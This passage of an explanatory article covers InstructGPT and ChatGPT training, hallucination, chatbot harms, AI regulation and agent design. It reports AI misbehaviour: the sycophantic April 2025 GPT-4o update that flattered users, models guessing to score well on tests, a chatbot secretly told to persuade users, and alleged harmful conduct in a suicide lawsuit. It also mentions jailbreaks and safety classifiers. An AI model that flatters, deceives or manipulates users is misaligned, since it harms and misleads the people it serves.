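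In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the step 1 model. The team set β to 0.02. If a 100-token answer scores 2 and each token is twice as likely as it was under the step 1 model, the logarithm of π/π₀ is 100 × 0.69 = 69. The penalty is then 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4, which leaves a reward of 0.6. If another 100-token answer scores 1.5 but its tokens are each only 10% more likely, the penalty is about 0.2, which leaves 1.3. Training therefore favours the second answer, despite its lower score.

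Step 3 took about 5 × 10²¹ operations for the largest model, under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training can't teach it much. InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages fits this explanation. At least 96% of its further training data was in English, yet it could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog when asked in French. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with more story ideas.

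### Why labellers preferred a model a hundredth of the size

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes and had labellers compare its answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt.

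The test prompts had been written for InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same.

About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing or a list of ideas. For those, people will usually prefer an answer that does what they asked to a more knowledgeable one that does not, so the small model could do better even though it had no more knowledge than the large one. The choice of training data mattered for the same reason. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, mostly ones whose answers software can mark, such as classifying a sentence. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time.

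InstructGPT also made things up less often. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These preferences came from a fairly small and unusual group. The labellers were contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI who had passed a screening test. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and had to guess what each customer wanted. For most comparisons, the team asked only one labeller. A second group, which had neither taken the screening test nor produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. This makes it unlikely that the model had just learned the first group's quirks, although the second group came from the same two companies.

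### What got worse

Step 3 lowered the model's scores on several older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that accompanies better behaviour. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model continued to train on predicting text. After this change InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on one of the affected benchmarks but remained behind on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

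The labellers' preferences also produced new faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the ball in because it is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. The researchers suspect that the model hedged because their instructions told labellers to reward humility. When it introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) similarly blamed the chatbot's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers. Human ratings can teach a model to flatter its users in much the same way.

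InstructGPT's greater obedience also extended to harmful requests. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told both models to be respectful, but more when the prompt asked for offensive text. During training, the labellers had prioritised helpfulness to the user over truth and harmlessness.

### A "research preview" on 30 November 2022

OpenAI made ChatGPT with the same three steps, starting from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The main difference was in the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies within conversations they had held with the chatbot. The model has no memory between turns, so the software gives it the conversation so far each time, and it predicts the assistant's next reply. A user can therefore write "make it shorter" without repeating the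 original request.

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. Forbes reported that the company had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products (cited in Willison, 2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the magazine, "None of us were that enamored by it." The company returned to the chatbot in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on among its staff. Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2023). It had a million users within five days.

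ChatGPT relied on technology that was already in use. InstructGPT models had been the standard choice for OpenAI's customers since January. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw ability was hardly different from that of earlier models, but that it was easier to access and use. The earlier models were mainly for developers, who paid by the amount of text and often had to refine their prompts. ChatGPT was a free web page where people could judge it on their own questions and post screenshots of the replies.

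Another release from the same week gives some support to Schulman's explanation. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, also a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reports. Developers welcomed it, but hardly anyone else heard of it. However, ChatGPT had both the free page and extra training on conversations, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

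### Image generators

Forbes also cited the excitement over Stable Diffusion as a reason for OpenAI's change of mind. This program and OpenAI's own DALL-E 2, both released in 2022, turn a written description into a picture by a method called *diffusion*. In training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. As with text prediction, nobody has to label the right answer, because the software records the noise it adds. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the network remove a little at a time, often over about 50 steps, using the user's description in place of the caption. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. This let it run on a gaming computer, and its makers published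 the weights so that anyone could use it.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Other companies already had chatbots. Google had LaMDA, and its sister company DeepMind had Sparrow, which was trained with human feedback and could search the internet, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time. Neither was open to everyone online. Rivals released their own chatbots after ChatGPT's success. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude.

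Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, have also published the weights of their language models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these *open-weight* models without sending text to the developer, or fine-tune them for other purposes. In November 2026 Willison was running one of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on his laptop.

### 1.2 billion weekly users

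ChatGPT's early growth is uncertain. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) repeats an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. People with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Willison considered that number much more reliable in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

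OpenAI has since published counts of weekly users. It announced 100 million on 6 November 2023, according to Gergely, in *Inside OpenAI*, and had more than 200 million a year later, according to IBM's *ChatGPT turns 2* (2024). The fastest growth came next, with 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October, according to Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800M weekly active users* (2025). Growth then slowed, and the count was 900 million in late February 2026, CTV News reported. OpenAI reached a billion about seven months later than the end of 2025, when it had hoped to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

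OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT is 1.2 billion weekly users, which it announced at its developer conference in September 2026. It repeated the figure in early December and said that more than 100 million of these users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The number of different people is probably somewhat lower. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the count treats each login as one user and identifies visitors without an account by browser cookies. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in would therefore count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody outside the company can say how large the difference is.

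*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is also the best evidence of what people do with the chatbot. Software classified a sample of messages so that no researcher had to read them. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025.

| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as advice or teaching | 28.3% |
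| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Everything else | 22.3% |

The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The other 11% were mostly personal reflection or play. Writing was the most common use at work. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Work messages also increased, but more slowly.

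Programming made up a small share of use in the sample. But the sample covered only adults logged in to consumer accounts. It left out business subscriptions and the programs that developers connect directly to OpenAI's models, so it almost certainly understates how much people use these models for work, especially programming.

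## Harms from chatbots

Training rewards a chatbot for producing likely text and highly rated answers. These are usually true and helpful, but when they are not, the chatbot often invents facts or gives unearned praise. People also use chatbots to harm others.

### Why a chatbot makes up a birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

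Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately, and a little-known person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many of a forest's species only once has probably missed many others.

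Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A language model can sort them if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the same model writes its own statements,

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

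V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining keeps it small. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must therefore get roughly 19% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

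A model can escape this limit by saying "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, even when the model declines to answer and so states nothing false.

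Other false answers arise because models receive text as tokens rather than as individual letters. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked how many Ds there are in the word, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and found one D.

### Tests that reward a guess

Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it does not know. If it guesses, it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers, on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

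They propose telling the model in each test how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is exactly 75% sure would then average 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, and a model that is less sure would lose points on average by guessing.

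Human feedback can encourage a chatbot to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the reward model may score a plausible made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. This depends on the raters' instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility, and that model hedged too much instead.

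### The case of Varghese v. China Southern Airlines

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who normally worked in state courts, used ChatGPT to research a reply for a federal court. ChatGPT invented several earlier decisions that supported his client, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines.

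*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes a court decision that ChatGPT made up. The fake decision named real judges and used a docket number from another case. It began with a claim over a man's death, then moved on to a passenger who had lost his seat to overbooking. It also cited other decisions that did not exist. Legal citations are arbitrary, so a model can easily get the form right and the content wrong.

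Schwartz could not find the full text of Varghese but kept this from the court. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases, yet Schwartz and a colleague did not begin to admit the truth until late May. Judge Castel wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted it promptly. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

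Others did the same despite the publicity. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about invented material of this kind, and it had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184 entries, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-software company Vaquill. Some of the people involved had no lawyer. The increase partly reflects wider use of chatbots and more careful checking by courts, so it does not mean that the models are getting worse.

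Connecting a model to a library of real documents reduces hallucinations less than one might expect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up sources still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

The most widely quoted comparison of current models is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It tests them on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

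The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From the two measures, readers can calculate how often a model is wrong across all the questions. Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
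|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | between 65% and 79% | between 12% and 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate because it guesses on many of the few questions it cannot answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers in total than Opus 5.5, which has a lower rate. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, by declining most of the questions it cannot answer. Even LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%. The last column is the most useful for someone who will not check the answers, and the Gemini models do best on it.

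Hallucination rates for the same model can differ greatly between tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the model, down from 92% for its predecessor.

Models have improved on this test. In November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Fable 5.2 gave more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed the questions that had become too easy.

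### Flattery and dependence

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training a chatbot on their preferences can therefore lead it to flatter its users, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release.

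Some users became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many complained that the company restored it for paying users within days. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that another 0.15%, possibly overlapping, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Each figure represents about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The estimates don't measure whether the chatbot helps or harms these people.

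There is still little research on the harms of chatbots. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. But the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users are likely to have.

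OpenAI now faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight US states sued it on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

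### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

A company can also use its chatbot to change people's minds. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Such crude attempts are easy to notice, so researchers have studied how persuasive a more skilful chatbot could be.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved them by about 12.9 points. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and prepared for about eight hours each.

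The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. In this setting, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

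The persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model by about 21. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

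All these participants had agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

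The hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that was about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The hidden instructions had few chances to work. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen universal basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Low exposure explains only part of the difference between the hidden instructions and the open conversation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did encounter the topic, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the open conversation's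 effect, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than an argument.

The tenfold difference may shrink with time, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the effects in the British experiments, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain. Even a small lasting shift could matter in a close election if a company steered hundreds of millions of users in the same direction. No experiment has tested a popular chatbot over several years, or a campaign in which people seek out the chatbot's political advice.

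### Deepfakes and invented journalists

The image generators of 2022 and similar programs for voices and video made it much cheaper to produce a *deepfake*, a realistic fake picture or recording of a real person. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. Many deepfakes are sexual images of women and girls, made without their consent. A US law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

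Effects on elections are much harder to establish. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, but nobody knows how many did not vote because of it.

The effect of influence campaigns that use chatbots is also hard to measure. The Record reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, with local staff who apparently did not know its purpose. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social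 media seemed to attract little attention. This evidence covers how far the material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The chatbot reduced the work of writing in both campaigns, but the operators still needed people and outlets to spread the results.

### A laboratory test of dangerous knowledge

A chatbot that can explain a school chemistry experiment may also be able to help someone make a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but refusals are learned from examples and work less reliably on requests unlike those examples. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past them. (Prompt injection, in which the misleading text comes from a web page or file, is mainly a danger for agents.)

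Language models now beat experts on some written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

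Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. On the easiest of these tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even if they did not finish.

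Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025, before the trial began, because it could no longer rule out that its new model would give meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that summer. Both companies use *classifiers*, separate models that check requests and answers and can block a reply even after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot. The trial does not make these precautions unreasonable, because a single successful attack could kill many people, someone with training might benefit more than a novice, and models have improved considerably since 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers do not protect against misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can leave the classifiers out.

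### Call centres

Chatbots can harm workers even when they give good answers. Customer service jobs are likely to be affected because much of the work is answering questions in text or speech. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved to another job stayed in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

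The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that does not prove that chatbots caused it. Hiring in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, seems to be evidence against this. The Straits Times reported that, according to the country's industry association, contact-centre and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. That figure includes other kinds of office work, so call-centre jobs may have grown more slowly. Companies may also be moving work to the Philippines from more expensive countries while employing fewer people overall.

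### How the EU's AI Act came to cover chatbots

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it based the rules on what a system was for. A program that selects job applicants would face strict requirements, while one that recommends films would face hardly any. This approach suited single-purpose systems, but the same chatbot can assess a job application, suggest a film or write a poem. During the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, member states and the European Parliament therefore added rules that apply to general-purpose models whatever people use them for.

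The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of that, while the largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no maximum hallucination rate for any model.

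The rules take effect in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on some uses, including harmful manipulation.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of new general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's power to fine those developers.
- **2 August 2027:** the same duties for models released before August 2025.

The original timetable also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and for most of the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

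## How a language model is connected to tools

In 2022 a chatbot could tell a programmer how to fix a faulty program, but the programmer had to paste the answer into a file, run the program and report what happened. In an agent, the language model still only produces text, but other software carries out these steps.

### The agent loop

The software around the model keeps a *history*, a growing text that begins with the user's goal and a description of each available tool. It then runs a loop:

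```
history = goal + descriptions of the tools
repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    result = run(tool call)
    add result to history
```

A *tool call* is a structured request, such as `{"tool": "read_file", "name": "prices.py"}`, which ordinary software can carry out without interpreting a sentence.

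Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in the code of an online shop. In the first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests. Eleven pass and one fails, because a 10% discount on a price of 100 should give 90 but the program gives 99.9. In the second turn, the model calls a tool to read the file that calculates prices, and the software adds the file's contents to the history, including the line `return price - discount / 100`. In the third turn, the model replaces that line with `return price * (1 - discount / 100)`, and the software confirms that the file was saved. In the fourth turn, the model runs the tests again and all twelve pass. Its next reply is a message to the user without a tool call, so the loop ends.

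The loop contains nothing specific to prices or tests. The model chooses every step based on the history, whereas with the original Alexa, a developer had to program what followed each kind of request.

The software has to send the model the whole history each turn, as in a ChatGPT conversation. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens over 50 turns, although the final history is only 50,000 tokens long. Developers reduce the computation by storing and reusing results for the part of the history that has not changed.

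### ReAct: thinking between actions

By 2022, researchers had found that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps, a method called *chain of thought*. A model that only reasons this way cannot look anything up, so it may base later steps on a made-up fact. Other researchers had let models take actions, but with little written reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by letting a model write a "thought" before or between actions. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the history, where it can record a plan or what remains to be done.

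The team used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training it further. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could fetch the first five sentences of a page, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages (HotpotQA) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
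| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | – | 45% | 71% |
| Buying a product that fits a description (WebShop) | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best prompt without thoughts. Thoughts seem to have helped most in long tasks. In one game, the model without thoughts kept trying actions that could not work because the sink held no pepper shaker. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct's advantage was that it made up less. Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers and attributed 56% of the failures with reasoning only to hallucination, and none of ReAct's.

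It is less clear why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in household tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to the thoughts or their position between actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for later agents, because developers now train models to reason and call tools without examples from users. The ReAct team saw an early sign that such training would work. They fine-tuned a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 successful runs, and it beat every prompting method they tried on a PaLM model with 62 billion.

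### Tool-calling interfaces and AutoGPT

ReAct's software had to find each action in the model's text, and it could fail if the wording varied slightly. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it had trained to write tool calls in a fixed format. A developer describes each tool by its name, purpose and the information it needs, much like the intents and slots of an Alexa skill. Unlike a skill, a tool needs no sample sentences, because a language model can use it after reading its description in the prompt. The fixed format lets software read the call, but the call can still contain mistakes, such as the wrong date for a flight search.

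In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that kept GPT-4 working toward a few goals the user typed in. It had GPT-4 break the goals into tasks, search the web, write files and decide what to do next. By default a person approved each action, but users could switch this off and leave the program running. Within weeks AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, though it rarely finished anything substantial.

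### Lost goals, loops and 0.95²⁰

Early agents lost track of the goal partly because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once. In 2023, the limit for the standard version of GPT-4 was about 8,000 tokens, which a few long web pages could fill. The software then had to drop or summarise older parts of the history, which could remove a condition such as "under $140".

They also got stuck in loops. When the same search appears three times in the history, the model is likely to produce it a fourth time. Yao and colleagues described repeating earlier thoughts and actions as a frequent error in ReAct. In their sample, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including these loops, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. A limit on the number of turns, like the one in the pseudocode, limits the cost of a loop but does not complete the task.

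The third problem is compounding error. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must be right, it succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so a small improvement in the model can make a large difference to long tasks.

This calculation understates the chance of success when an agent can detect and repair its mistakes. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps, and the agent retries each of those with the same 95% chance of getting it right. Only about 0.5% of steps then end in an uncaught error, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 90%. In the shop example, a wrong edit in the third turn would have caused a test to fail in the fourth, and the agent could have made another edit.

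In other situations the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that mistakes are independent, but a false statement in the history can cause several more. An agent also cannot keep retrying some actions until it gets them right, such as sending an email or buying a non-refundable ticket. How far an agent can be trusted with a long task therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The most important factor is whether something in the task reliably reveals mistakes while they can still be undone.

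### Models that operate a screen

A tool call works only if someone has built the tool. Many programs and websites have no interface for other software, but nearly all have one for people. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could use the interfaces made for people. The loop is the same, but the tool calls are instructions such as "click at 412, 230" or "type Lisbon", and the result of each action is a screenshot. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

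This gave agents access to far more software, but tasks took more steps. A flight search may take one call to an airline's system but a dozen clicks and keystrokes on its website, any of which can go wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues list typical problems in such research systems. Advertisements and pop-ups distracted one system, another got the positions of small buttons wrong, and a third had trouble with animations on a phone's screen. Screenshots also took more computation to process than text.

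### One connector for many tools

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting models to tools and data. Before that, developers usually had to write a separate connector for every combination of AI application and service, so 10 applications and 20 services could need 200 connectors. With a shared format, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30.

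A company that wants agents to use its calendar software, for example, runs a small program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, such as "find a free hour", with a description of each. The agent's software adds the list to the history, passes on the model's calls and returns the results. OpenAI and Google both announced support for the protocol in spring 2025. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the protocol also gives a company one place to record what agents do and to restrict them to approved tools. It doesn't help a model choose the right tool, and a long list of descriptions takes up space in the history.

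### Coding agents and teams

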